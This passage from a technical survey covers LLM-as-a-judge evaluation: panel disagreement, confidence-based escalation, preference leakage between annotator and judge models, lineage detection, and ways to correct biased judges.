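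Some of the panel's errors reflect close votes among the 100 people who labelled each item. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had no label that at least half of the people chose. The other 29 are harder to explain this way, since at least half of the people chose the same label.

How much review a panel needs depends heavily on the task. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, all nine model judgments agreed on 85.8% of 39,698 decisions about whether an answer met a stated criterion, so reviewing every split would mean checking only about 14% of the decisions. MNLI is an unusually hard case, partly because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

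### Do judges split where people do?

If judges disagree mostly on ambiguous questions, their disagreement is weak evidence about the judges themselves. In Kohli's data, judge disagreement was only loosely related to human disagreement. The rank correlation between the panel's entropy and the entropy of the human labels was 0.30, so one ranking accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other. The panel's votes also matched the spread of human labels less well on the items that divided people most, and the judges often settled on one label when people had not.

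Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, report a clearer connection. They took one yes-or-no classification task from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. The three researchers and 13 language models labelled the same 100 texts per study, with the same written instructions. For each text, they measured the models' disagreement by Gini impurity,

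$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of models that answered yes. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly divided.

In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 on texts that all three people labelled the same way and 0.250 on texts that split them. In the other seven, the figures were 0.085 and 0.239. With 13 models, one dissenter gives a score of 0.14 and two give 0.26, so even on the texts that divided people, the typical vote was something like 11 to 2. Model disagreement is a useful sign that people will disagree, but people can still disagree when most of the models agree.

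Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to vague instructions, and tested this by writing clearer ones for one study. Agreement among the three human labellers (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed more with people. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions. For a benchmark, this suggests rewriting the judging prompt before replacing a judge, at least when people and models split on the same questions. However, the labellers were the researchers themselves, and GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped draft the original instructions. The study's task, classifying political texts, is also more definite than choosing the better of two chat answers.

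A single judge's uncertainty is a weaker guide to where people disagree. A judge that scores an answer gives some probability to every possible score. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether this distribution is wider where people disagree. On 961 MT-Bench comparisons with several human votes each, the correlations were between 0.14 and 0.27 in most settings, and close to zero when Llama 3.1 8B ranked the answers directly. In a second dataset, where people rated single answers, GPT-4o's correlations were 0.24 for helpfulness, 0.36 for correctness and 0.32 for coherence, with no correlation for complexity or verbosity.

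Asking a judge for an explanation before its verdict makes this signal harder to read. When GPT-4o ranked pairs of answers on MT-Bench, the average spread of its judgments was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1 without an explanation and 0.012 with one. The explanation made the judge look almost certain, but its accuracy rose only from 85.9% to 87.3%.

### Pooled labels can flatter a judge

Contested questions also complicate checks on judges. Projects commonly combine several people's ratings into one label, usually the median or the majority, and measure how well the judge agrees with it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* that this can make a judge look better than a person when it isn't.

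In one of their examples, six people rated how well each of 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to changes in their code, explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages where the ratings were furthest apart, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, again by Krippendorff's alpha, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.40. This gap exaggerates GPT-4's advantage, because a median of six ratings is much less noisy than one person's rating, so anyone would agree with it more closely. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

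Evaluating judges on contested items has a second problem. If a researcher selects items because three people disagreed on them, those three will necessarily agree poorly, but the selection doesn't lower the judge's agreement in the same way. On the most contested summaries of computer code, GPT-4 Turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. When He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place, using only the other two raters to decide which summaries were contested, that person led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code. On the same summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's lead was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

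Over all items, the best judge from each of the three original studies scored below the human baseline, although the difference was uncertain for code readability, the smallest dataset. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on these results. This seems to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues' finding that recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. The tasks may explain the difference, since rating quality on a scale depends more on taste than answering yes or no from written rules does. Benchmark judging is closer to rating on a scale. A project that validates a judge on pooled labels should therefore hold out one person at a time and score that person the same way as the judge.

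### Accepting some verdicts and escalating the rest

Instead of reviewing split votes, a project can let a judge decide only when it is confident, and pass the remaining questions to a stronger judge or a person. The confidence threshold is hard to set because judges tend to be overconfident, so a judge that reports 90% confidence may be right much less often.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold with a few hundred human labels. To measure confidence, they show the judge several examples of one person's preferences, ask for its verdict, and repeat this for up to five simulated people. Confidence is the average probability of the winning answer, so it is low when the simulated people disagree. The user then picks a tolerated rate of disagreement α. If the threshold comes from a representative sample of human labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

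$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{judge gives a verdict}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The method starts from a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the labelled comparisons it would accept, then calculates the highest true disagreement rate reasonably compatible with that count. It stops before this upper bound exceeds α. If α and δ are both 10%, and the judge accepts 100 comparisons and disagrees with people on five, the bound is about 9% and the threshold passes. With six disagreements, the bound is just over 10% and the threshold fails.

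Jung and colleagues ran three judges in sequence: Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Questions on which one judge had low confidence went to the next, and those on which GPT-4 Turbo also had low confidence were left unanswered. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, with a target of 85% agreement with humans and 500 human labels, the three judges answered 63.2% of questions and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. GPT-4 Turbo decided only 17.5% of the answered questions. When GPT-4 Turbo was used alone, with a threshold chosen because it met the target on the labelled sample, it answered about as many questions but met the target in only 54% of trials.

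The guarantee assumes that the labelled comparisons come from the same population as the new ones, but the answers to be judged often come from new models. Jung and colleagues tested this case by dividing the models into two groups, setting thresholds using one group's answers and judging the other's. The method still met its target in more than 90% of trials, with slightly lower coverage.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler measure of confidence that needs only two runs of one judge. The judge sees the pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities that the same answer is better. If a judge gives an answer 90% when it comes first and 20% when it comes second, it looks confident each time, but mostly because of the answer's position. The average is 55%, and its entropy is 0.688, close to the maximum of 0.693.

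SCOPE sets its threshold using a running total. With a tolerated error rate of 10%, each correct verdict on a labelled comparison adds 0.1 and each wrong one subtracts 0.9, and the threshold is acceptable if the total is at least 1. A judge that accepts 100 comparisons may therefore make nine errors, where Jung and colleagues would allow five. This looser limit comes with a weaker guarantee. SCOPE keeps the error rate below 10% on average over many possible labelled samples, while Jung and colleagues guarantee it for at least nine samples in ten. SCOPE's measured error rates averaged between 9.7% and 9.9%, so many individual samples presumably led to rates above 10%.

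The table shows the results for the smallest and largest of its four judges, with 1,000 labelled comparisons and a limit of 10%.

| Benchmark | Errors when judging everything, Qwen 2.5 7B | Share accepted, Qwen 2.5 7B | Errors when judging everything, Llama 3.1 70B | Share accepted, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 54.3% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% | 43.0% | 19.8% | 58.3% |
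| RewardBench | 24.3% | 59.4% | 13.4% | 93.5% |

Coverage falls quickly with stricter limits. At a 5% limit, the Llama judge accepted only 7% of the MT-Bench comparisons and the Qwen judge 2%. The method also assumes that labelled and new comparisons are interchangeable, and it leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. It needs the judge's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

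### Which items deserve a human label?

Questions that judges decline often go to people, but these tend to be questions that people can't settle either. In a follow-up test by Jung and colleagues, an average of 90% of annotators backed the majority choice on questions the judges accepted, compared with 82% on questions the judges declined. A human label on an ambiguous question costs as much as any other but may show little more than that opinions differ.

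Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tries to separate real disagreement among people from the judge's ignorance of what people think. Imagine two questions for which the best estimate is that people split evenly. For one, 50 people have already voted, 25 each way. For the other, nobody has voted and the judge is guessing. The entropy of the estimate is the same, but a new label is far more informative for the second question. Lail writes this as

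$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I$$

where *p* is the true distribution of people's labels and *m* is the current estimate of it. The first term on the right is the disagreement that would remain however many labels one bought, and *I* is the part that new labels can reduce.

The estimate *m* treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts that 80% of people would answer yes, and this prediction counts as five labels. If two of five actual people answer yes, the new estimate is (5 × 0.8 + 2)/10, or 60%. A regression on labels already collected estimates how many labels each prediction should count as. The method doesn't guarantee error rates, because it only decides where to collect labels. It also assumes that features such as an item's similarity to labelled items indicate how far to trust the judge.

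Lail tested this on 3,113 ChaosNLI items with GPT-5.6 Terra as judge, sending a tenth of the items for labelling. Choosing items by the judge's ignorance removed 15.0 units of error from the estimates, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed nearly as much, 14.3. The regression had estimated that the judge was almost equally trustworthy on every item, so the ranking by ignorance depended mostly on label counts. There is not yet evidence from real data that the more elaborate method is worth the extra work.

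Asking the judge how sure it is would be worse. In another of Lail's tests, the judge predicted rolls of three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was so informative that the predictions were almost perfect.

### Why confidence and agreement can miss leakage

These methods catch errors when a judge is unsure, but leakage is likely to make a related judge confident. If a student has learned GPT-4o's layout and phrasing, a GPT-4o judge may confidently prefer its answers in both orders, and SCOPE would then accept the verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which describes a cheap judge that passes uncertain verdicts to a stronger one, provides some evidence of this kind of failure. The cheap judge's confidence was less reliable on pairs designed to mislead judges through style,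 because it was confidently wrong.

Human labels in the calibration set don't necessarily solve this. If those labels cover answers from ordinary models, they show how often the judge errs on those answers, but not how often it errs on answers from a student trained on its relative's data. Jung and colleagues' test with new models is encouraging, but they divided the models at random, so it doesn't show what happens when the new model learned from the judge. The safest calibration set would include the student's answers.

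Even then, the guarantee limits the number of errors but not their direction. Suppose a student should win half of the accepted comparisons, and the judge is wrong on 10% of them. The win rate stays at 50% if the errors fall evenly on both sides, but rises to 60% if they all favour the student. Compared with human judgments of Li and colleagues' students, GPT-4o overrated its own student by about 5 or 6 points, a bias that a 10% error limit would allow.

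A panel has the same weakness if its judges are all related to the annotator. Three judges from the annotator's model family may all pick its student's answer, giving an entropy of zero and an inflated score. Adding a judge from another developer doesn't always produce disagreement either. When GPT-4o's student was compared with Llama's, Gemini, which had trained neither, overrated GPT-4o's student even more than GPT-4o did. Anyone comparing the two judges would have concluded that GPT-4o, if anything, underrated its own student.

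### When disagreement exposes leakage

Leakage shows up when related and unrelated judges disagree and the related judge is usually the one that chose the student. Vote entropy can't reveal this because it treats votes for and against the student alike. The useful comparison is between the number of questions on which only the related judge chose the student and the number on which only the unrelated judge did.

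On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o and Gemini each judged a comparison between their own Mistral students. GPT-4o gave its student a win rate 18.3 points higher than Gemini did, a difference of about 147 of the 805 questions. The number of questions on which the judges disagreed isn't public. If it was 242, or three in ten, then GPT-4o alone chose its student on about 195 of them, and Gemini alone chose that student on about 47. A difference that large would be practically impossible if each disagreement had been equally likely to go either way.

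Suppose the judges also disagreed on 242 questions about the students that learned only from preference labels, where the leakage score was 2.7%. The counts would be about 132 and 110, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two panels would have the same average entropy, so researchers who looked only at how often the judges split would see no difference between them.

If two judges disagree on three questions in ten, their scores have to differ by about 4 points on AlpacaEval's 805 questions, or 5 points on the 500 in Arena-Hard v0.1, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That threshold may be harder to reach in a project with a single student and an ordinary baseline. Only one of its judges is related to anything in the comparison, so the gap may be about half as large as in an experiment where two related judges favor opposite sides.

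A consistent split still doesn't prove leakage, since GPT-4o might rate long answers higher than Gemini does, or be the less accurate judge. To check for both, a project can train a second student on an unrelated annotator's data and have the same two judges compare it with the same baseline on the same prompts. If length bias explains the split, GPT-4o should also favour the second student when that student's answers are as long. A gap that appears only for the student trained on GPT-4o's data is much better evidence of leakage, provided the two students are of similar quality.

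## How can a project keep its annotators and judges apart?

The most direct protection against preference leakage is to hold out a judge from a different model family than the annotator and use it only for the final scores. Leaving the judge's labels out of the training data isn't enough, because a project can still fit a student to the judge's preferences by trying many versions and keeping the one the judge scores highest.

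*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict rule for keeping annotators and judges apart. One model supplies the training labels, and a model from another family supplies the final scores. The project never uses the scoring model for training, early stopping, tuning, choosing prompts, setting thresholds or any other model selection.

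### How preferences leak through selection

Suppose a project saves ten equally good versions of a student, but their styles suit the judge to different degrees, which makes their win rates vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will on average be about 3 points above the mean of the ten, entirely because of its style.

The other uses on the list work in much the same way. Early stopping ends training when the judge scores the student highest, and tuning picks the settings that produce the highest scores. In DPO, for example, tuning with a judge related to the annotator would tend to select a low β, which lets the student move further towards the annotator's preferences. A threshold can decide which preference pairs enter the training data, so setting it by the judge's scores selects data that raises those scores.

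Prompts can cause leakage in two ways. A project that tries twenty system prompts and keeps the best may only have found the layout that the judge rewards. The judge's instructions also need to stay fixed. Rewording them moved one of Li and colleagues' leakage scores by 10 points, so a project that chooses the wording after seeing the results can partly control its scores.

Tuning prompts against a related judge doesn't always inflate the score. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes developers optimizing an agent's prompts with judges from the agent's own model family. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 12 held-out tasks, the improvement was 0.129, compared with 0.069 with the original judges. Twelve tasks are too few to show that the gain was larger, but there was no sign of inflation.

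A project still needs feedback during development. Nahhas and colleagues tuned their models with the training judge's labels, so the judge that gave the final score played no part in tuning. But a training judge can be a poor guide to when training should stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or close to the last checkpoint. But with the weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the score from a panel of three stronger judges peaked midway through training. On HealthBench, the student trained with GPT-4o-mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

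Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that doesn't need a judge. The student writes answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, and the team then calculates how probable the same answers are without the criteria. Averaged over tokens and answers, the gap is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, criteria})\right]$$

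A gap near zero means the student would write nearly the same answers without seeing the criteria. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This method requires written criteria. Without them, a project could use a development judge from a third family, unrelated to both the annotator and the held-out judge.

The training judge should preferably be a different model from the student, too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's hidden traits can pass to a student through scores alone when both are the same model. In eight settings where this happened, the average effect was 0.041 with the student's own model as judge, −0.007 with an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 0.012 with a model from another family. Using a different model from the same family was enough to remove this effect, but it is not enough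 to remove the shared tastes that cause preference leakage.

### A test on children's stories

Nahhas and colleagues applied their rule to 33,052 short stories written by Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each story answered one of 343 requests that combined an age, a moral and a culture, such as one for a story about honesty for eight-year-olds in an Arab setting. Llama 3.1 8B supplied the training labels, and Yi-1.5 9B gave the final scores. Both models rated how well each story reflected the culture's customs and values on a scale from 1 to 5.

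Llama failed to give a valid rating for 33% of the stories and Yi for 26%. The team compared all methods on the 17,965 stories that both had rated, so that every method ranked the same candidates. This slightly breached the separation, because Llama's failures affected which stories were in the test.

The team measured how well each method put the best stories for a request at the top. If *r_i* is Yi's rating of the story in position *i*, the top five are worth

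$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{2^{r_i} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Before the discount for position, a story rated 5 counts for 31 and a story rated 3 counts for 7. The nDCG is the discounted total divided by the highest total possible for that request, so a perfect top five scores 1.

| Method | nDCG |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.571 |
| Teacher, trained on Llama's ratings | 0.577 |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 0.615 |
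| Llama's ratings used directly | 0.689 |
| Distilled ranker, trained to imitate the teacher | 0.771 |

The most useful result is that sorting the stories by Llama's ratings did well with Yi as the judge, so some of what Llama rated highly was not specific to Llama.

The distilled ranker's success is harder to interpret. Nahhas and colleagues suggest that the teacher learned Llama's quirks and that the simpler distilled ranker filtered them out. But the teacher barely beat a random order, so the distilled ranker had little to learn from it. The paper also describes the distilled ranker in one place as trained on the teacher's outputs and in another as an off-the-shelf model (BGE-M3) with no training on these stories. The results include no score for the untrained model, so it is unclear how much Llama's labels contributed. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the distilled ranker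 is 0.200 above random in the main results but 0.384 above in the significance tests. The larger figure would mean an nDCG of about 0.955.

All of these scores use Yi's ratings, and the team doesn't report the same rankings scored with Llama's. The study shows that strict separation is practical, but the team didn't measure how much inflation it avoided. They could have done so without any new judging, because Llama had already rated every story in the shared pool. If the gain over random had been larger under Llama's ratings than under Yi's, the difference would have been a first estimate of the inflation.

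The two judges, Yi and Llama, may not be fully independent either. Nahhas and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably share training data, but point out that the judges' ratings correlated at 0.65 on a human-written set of moral stories and only 0.05 on another story dataset, so a shared background doesn't guarantee agreement. This is somewhat reassuring, but the judges could still share a bias on the stories where they agree.

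### Two annotators and two judges

A project can measure its own leakage with two annotators that also serve as judges. It trains one student on each annotator's data, using the same prompts and the same starting model, then has both judges compare both students with one fixed baseline. The win rates might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Student A | 58% | 52% |
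| Student B | 50% | 55% |

Student A scores 6 points higher with its own judge than with the other, and student B scores 5 points higher, for an average own-judge lift of 5.5 points. This is enough to change the winner, since student A leads by 8 points with judge A alone and trails by 3 with judge B alone. Averaging the two judges puts student A 2.5 points ahead, which is a fair estimate if the two lifts are about equal.

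Suppose each win rate is the sum of the student's quality, the judge's generosity and, where the two are related, a lift *L*. Then

$$\frac{(W_{AA} - W_{AB}) + (W_{BB} - W_{BA})}{2} = \frac{L_A + L_B}{2}$$

where *W_AB* is student A's win rate under judge B. Quality cancels within each bracket, because both terms concern the same student. Generosity cancels when the brackets are added. A single student judged by both judges would give only one bracket, and a generous judge would then look like a biased one.

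Like the preference leakage score, this average doesn't show how much each judge contributed. We could calculate that with scores from an accurate judge unrelated to either student. If that judge scored student A 2 points above student B, the lifts would be 6 points for judge A and 5 for judge B.

A lift can also have causes other than relatedness. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) used a similar design, in which two models each judged two pools of programs, one written by each model. The judges were slightly better at ranking the programs in their own pools. According to the study, this design can't separate familiarity from any other match between a judge and a pool, such as a style or level of difficulty that suits that judge. A two-by-two table gives only one measure of such a match, while a three-by-three table gives four, so researchers can check whether the related pairs stand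 out. Li and colleagues' main experiment had three annotator-judges, so it is more informative than a two-by-two design.

The test also needs enough questions. If the judges disagree on 30% of questions, the average lift has a margin of error of about 2.7 points on AlpacaEval's 805 questions, so a lift of 5.5 points would be distinguishable from chance. With 80 questions, the margin would be about 8.5 points, and the same lift would not be.

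### Reserving a family or dropping a vote

A project that can't train a second student can still reserve one model family for evaluation, as Dietz and colleagues suggest, so that no system under test uses it. If a project reserves Gemini, it can't use Gemini's answers, datasets that Gemini labelled or a reward model built on Google's Gemma. The project can enforce this for its own student if it knows where its data came from.

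A public benchmark can't enforce the separation between annotators and judges for everyone, because developers who know which judge it uses have a reason to train on that judge's output. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that any safeguard built into an evaluator, including a panel of judges from several model families, can also be built into a system. The model family reserved for judging would therefore need to change from time to time, and old scores would not be comparable with new ones.

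Dietz and colleagues prefer a panel that excludes the vote of any judge sharing lineage with the system it is scoring. *Who Judges Matters* shows why, as its judges gave their own families 3.4 to 8.4 points more than other judges did. *CoEval* similarly bars judges from the same company as the student. That isn't strict enough to prevent preference leakage, because a judge can also be related to the annotator. If a project fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GPT-4o's answers, this rule would exclude Meta's judges but keep OpenAI's.

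Dropping votes also gives different students different panels. Suppose three judges typically give win rates of 60%, 55% and 50%. A student that faces all three averages 55%, but an equally good student related to the strictest judge averages 57.5% without that judge's vote. A project comparing two students can avoid this by dropping the judge for both. A leaderboard with models from every family would have no judges left if it dropped every related judge for all models, so it would instead have to adjust for each judge's usual strictness before combining the scores.

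### When the judge is part of the system

The separation fails completely if a system contains its own judge. Dietz and colleagues simulated this with entries to TREC RAG 2024, an evaluation of systems that search documents to answer questions. The evaluation used Umbrela, an open-source tool in which a language model rates how relevant each document is. Among the 60 best entries, Umbrela's ratings and those of human assessors ranked about 8% of pairs of systems in opposite order.

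The team then re-sorted each system's documents by Umbrela's ratings. The human assessors rated the new results higher, so using a judge as a component can improve a system. But Umbrela could no longer measure the improvement properly. Its disagreement with people rose to 18% of pairs, and the rank correlation for the top 20 systems fell to 0.44, which corresponds to disagreement on about 28% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 with people.

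This case is extreme because the team sorted the documents with the same ratings that Umbrela used for scoring, which made near-perfect scores almost inevitable. A student model trained on a judge's labels copies the judge much less exactly, so its scores should be less inflated. The closest parallel in alignment research is the use of UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on GPT-4's scores, to pick the best of 16 answers for a benchmark that GPT-4 judged.

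### Which models learned from which?

All of these rules depend on knowing which models are related, and developers often don't publish this. A project may know its own annotator but not what its base model, reward model or judge was trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic both have terms that restrict using their models' outputs to train competing models, so a developer that broke these terms would be unlikely to disclose it.

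In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student model's annotator (or "teacher") from the student's text. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the output of five larger models. Measuring the similarity between the texts was almost useless for identifying the teacher, and so was measuring how predictable the student's text was to each teacher. For instance, the summaries written by Gemma's own student were less predictable to Gemma than those written by other students. Patterns in the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech did better, identifying the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but that is still too unreliable for deciding whether a judge is safe to use.

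An earlier version of the student makes the problem much easier. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, measure how much more predictable each candidate teacher's text became between the two versions. For a text *y* by a candidate teacher, the score is

$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

where ℓ is the average negative log-probability per token (lower means more predictable), *S* is the student and *R* is the earlier version.

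Suppose the value for text by teacher X falls from 1.40 in the earlier version to 1.05 in the student, while the value for text by teacher Y falls from 1.10 to 1.00. X is the likelier teacher, because its text became more predictable by 0.35 and Y's by only 0.10. Y's text has the lower value in the student because it was easy to predict all along.

Rawat and colleagues tested this on 19 students, with four candidate teachers for each. Their method identified the right teacher for all 19. Comparing the student's raw probabilities identified it for only two of the seven students taught by Llama 3.3 70B and none of the other 12. When they applied the method to public models, the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B was DeepSeek-R1. If QwQ did learn from DeepSeek-R1, a project that used one as annotator and the other as judge would have a related pair, even though the models come from different companies.

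The method needs probabilities from both the student and a suitable earlier version of it, which rules out most closed models as students. A closed model can still be a candidate teacher, because the score requires only its text. The experiments covered students that learned from one teacher's answers in the last stage of training. Real models often learn from several teachers, and a student that received only preference labels may not have seen any of its annotator's text. The method is therefore better at confirming a suspected relationship than at ruling one out.

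Other methods have different requirements. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether one model derives from another. It needs the source model's probabilities but only replies from the suspect model. *Watermark Basins* (2026) detects student models trained on text that carries a hidden statistical mark. The mark didn't reduce the students' accuracy in mathematics, but the teacher's developer has to add it in advance. Rawat and colleagues note that further training can often weaken or remove such marks. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that most existing tracing methods lack statistical guarantees. Rawat and colleagues partly address this with significance tests, and they report a match only if two separate sets of prompts point to the same teacher.

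### What recent reports disclose

The LLM-jp-4 models, which a Japanese research project released in 2026, are unusually well documented. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project builds training data only with models under open-source licences. The project excludes Claude, Llama and OpenAI's closed models, and rejects outside datasets if it finds that an excluded model helped make them. When the team found that a popular web dataset depended on Llama's ratings, they rebuilt it with Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The rule exists for legal reasons, but checking that data complies with it produces much of the lineage record that a project would need to avoid leakage.

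The documentation shows that the annotator and the judge both came from OpenAI. The annotator, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, wrote most of the answers and reasoning for supervised fine-tuning and filtered them by quality. For DPO, each student wrote four answers to a prompt, and GPT-OSS-120B scored them, mostly on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one, which produced about 155,000 pairs for the smaller student and 144,000 for the larger. The final judge was GPT-5.4. The licence rule for training data doesn't apply to judges.

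GPT-5.4 gave the larger LLM-jp-4 model 7.82 out of 10 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench and 7.86 on the English one, compared with 7.33 and 7.85 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On tests with answer keys, the two models scored about the same in Japanese (0.605 for LLM-jp-4 and 0.604 for GPT-OSS-20B), but LLM-jp-4 scored lower in English (0.650 compared with 0.704). LLM-jp-4 therefore compares better when GPT-5.4 is the judge. This could be leakage, but conversation and answer-key tests measure different skills, and GPT-5.4 might also favour GPT-OSS-20B because OpenAI made both.

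The comparison can't settle the question, because every model that GPT-5.4 scored either came from OpenAI or learned from GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen3 8B was included in the answer-key tests but not in the judged ones. A simple check would be to add it to the judged tests and have a Claude or Gemini judge score the same answers.

Strict separation also rules out using the same benchmark to select training data and to evaluate the finished model. The LLM-jp-4 team trained 16 test versions of their model to decide which of eight datasets to include, and compared them on several benchmarks, including MT-Bench. They left out one dataset partly because it lowered MT-Bench scores, then reported MT-Bench results for the finished models. The effect on those results is probably small, since the other benchmarks also influenced the choice.

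*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trained a model to act as a caregiver, comes closer to the strict rule. The student and its training judge were both Qwen models, but the main final judge was Claude Opus 4.7. Because the student might have learned Qwen's stylistic preferences, the researchers also had DeepSeek-V3.2 rescore a held-out sample and compared its scores with the training judge's. The paper names the model in each role, so readers can see that the remaining risk lies in the training.

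Naming the training judge matters even when the final judge is unrelated, because the choice of training judge may affect the results as much as the training itself. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained the same small Qwen model with five different judges, all using the same criteria. The results differed between judges about as much as they did between the trained and untrained models.

Comparing a judge's scores with a human annotator's is worthwhile, but it doesn't test for leakage. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how stored memories affect chatbots, made this comparison on 102 answers. On the 52 that tested whether a model brought up memories where they didn't belong, the judge gave exactly the same score as the annotator 54% of the time and agreed on whether the answer was acceptable 79% of the time.

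*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) names its main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and reports how much each judge's scores shift when it rates models from its own family. The shifts were at most 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which the study calls mild. That could still change a ranking, since LLM-jp-4 led GPT-OSS-20B by half a point on the Japanese MT-Bench. The study found that repeated runs of one judge varied by about 0.1 points, while judges from different families varied by about 1.4. Averaging three runs of GPT-5.4, as the LLM-jp-4 team did, therefore removes only a small part of the uncertainty.

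These reports are examples rather than a representative sample, and nobody seems to have counted how many projects disclose both their annotators and their judges. Disclosure can also conflict with Dietz and colleagues' recommendation that organized evaluations hide the judge's identity and instructions from developers, so that nobody can train for that judge. An organizer can do both by keeping the judge secret until submissions close, then publishing its exact version and instructions along with the students' answers. Other researchers could then rescore the answers with a different judge, even after the original is withdrawn.

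## What can be done when no unrelated judge is available?

A project may have no unrelated judge to hold out because its student learned from several model families, or because nobody knows what the base model learned from. The project can still try to make a related judge fairer, or correct that judge's scores with human labels. If neither works, it can test the student on tasks that don't need a judge. Human labels help most, but only if they cover answers from the student related to the judge.

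### Changing how the judge works

Li and colleagues tried five remedies on pairs of answers that people had already compared. The pairs came from MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and a reward-model benchmark called PPE. GPT-4 was the judge, and every pair included an answer from a related student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The team measured "error bias", where the "target" is the answer that GPT-4 might favour:

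$$\text{Error bias} = \frac{N(\text{judge picks target, people picked other})}{N(\text{people picked other})} - \frac{N(\text{judge picks other, people picked target})}{N(\text{people picked target})}$$

Suppose GPT-4 picked the target in 30 of 100 pairs where people preferred the other answer, and picked the other answer in 10 of another 100 pairs where people preferred the target. The error bias is 30% − 10%, or 20 percentage points. A bias of zero means that the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

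| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Correction that depends on the context | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made a large difference. It estimates the judge's bias from similar held-out comparisons and adjusts each verdict by that amount. The paper gives no margins of error, so the small changes from the warning and the paraphrasing may be noise.

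The single correction seems to have made things worse. It shifts every verdict by the same amount, based on how much probability the judge gives each side in a held-out set. The paper's description doesn't mention human labels at this step. Without them, the method can't distinguish a biased judge from one that is right about which side is better. If the target is usually the weaker answer, a judge may overrate it and still pick it less than half the time. Evening out the probabilities would then add to the bias.

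The paper also describes the pairs inconsistently. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a related student. According to the appendix, the other answer came from GPT-4 itself. If the appendix is right, the test measured self-preference, meaning whether GPT-4 prefers its own answers to its students', and the 7.3 would be little evidence of leakage.

Paraphrasing failed here, although rewriting answers to remove their style roughly halved the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini in the same team's other test. There are several possible reasons. In the other test, the team told the rewriting model which feature to remove, while general paraphrasing probably changes mostly the wording, which mattered least in that test. The human labels here also apply to the original answers, so if a paraphrase spoils the better answer, a judge that notices is counted as wrong. The other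 test had no human labels. The choice of paraphraser may also matter, since Mahbub and Feng found that self-preference returned once both answers were in the judge's own words. If the pairs did compare GPT-4 with its imitators, the answers' styles may already have been similar, leaving little for paraphrasing to remove.

A project with an open-weight judge can retrain it to reduce self-preference. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned Llama judges that chose between summaries, and found that training on human data reduced their self-preference the most. After this training, the smaller judge picked each model's summaries almost exactly half the time. A judge that chose at random would produce the same result, so it needs to be checked against human labels.

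### Correcting the score with human labels

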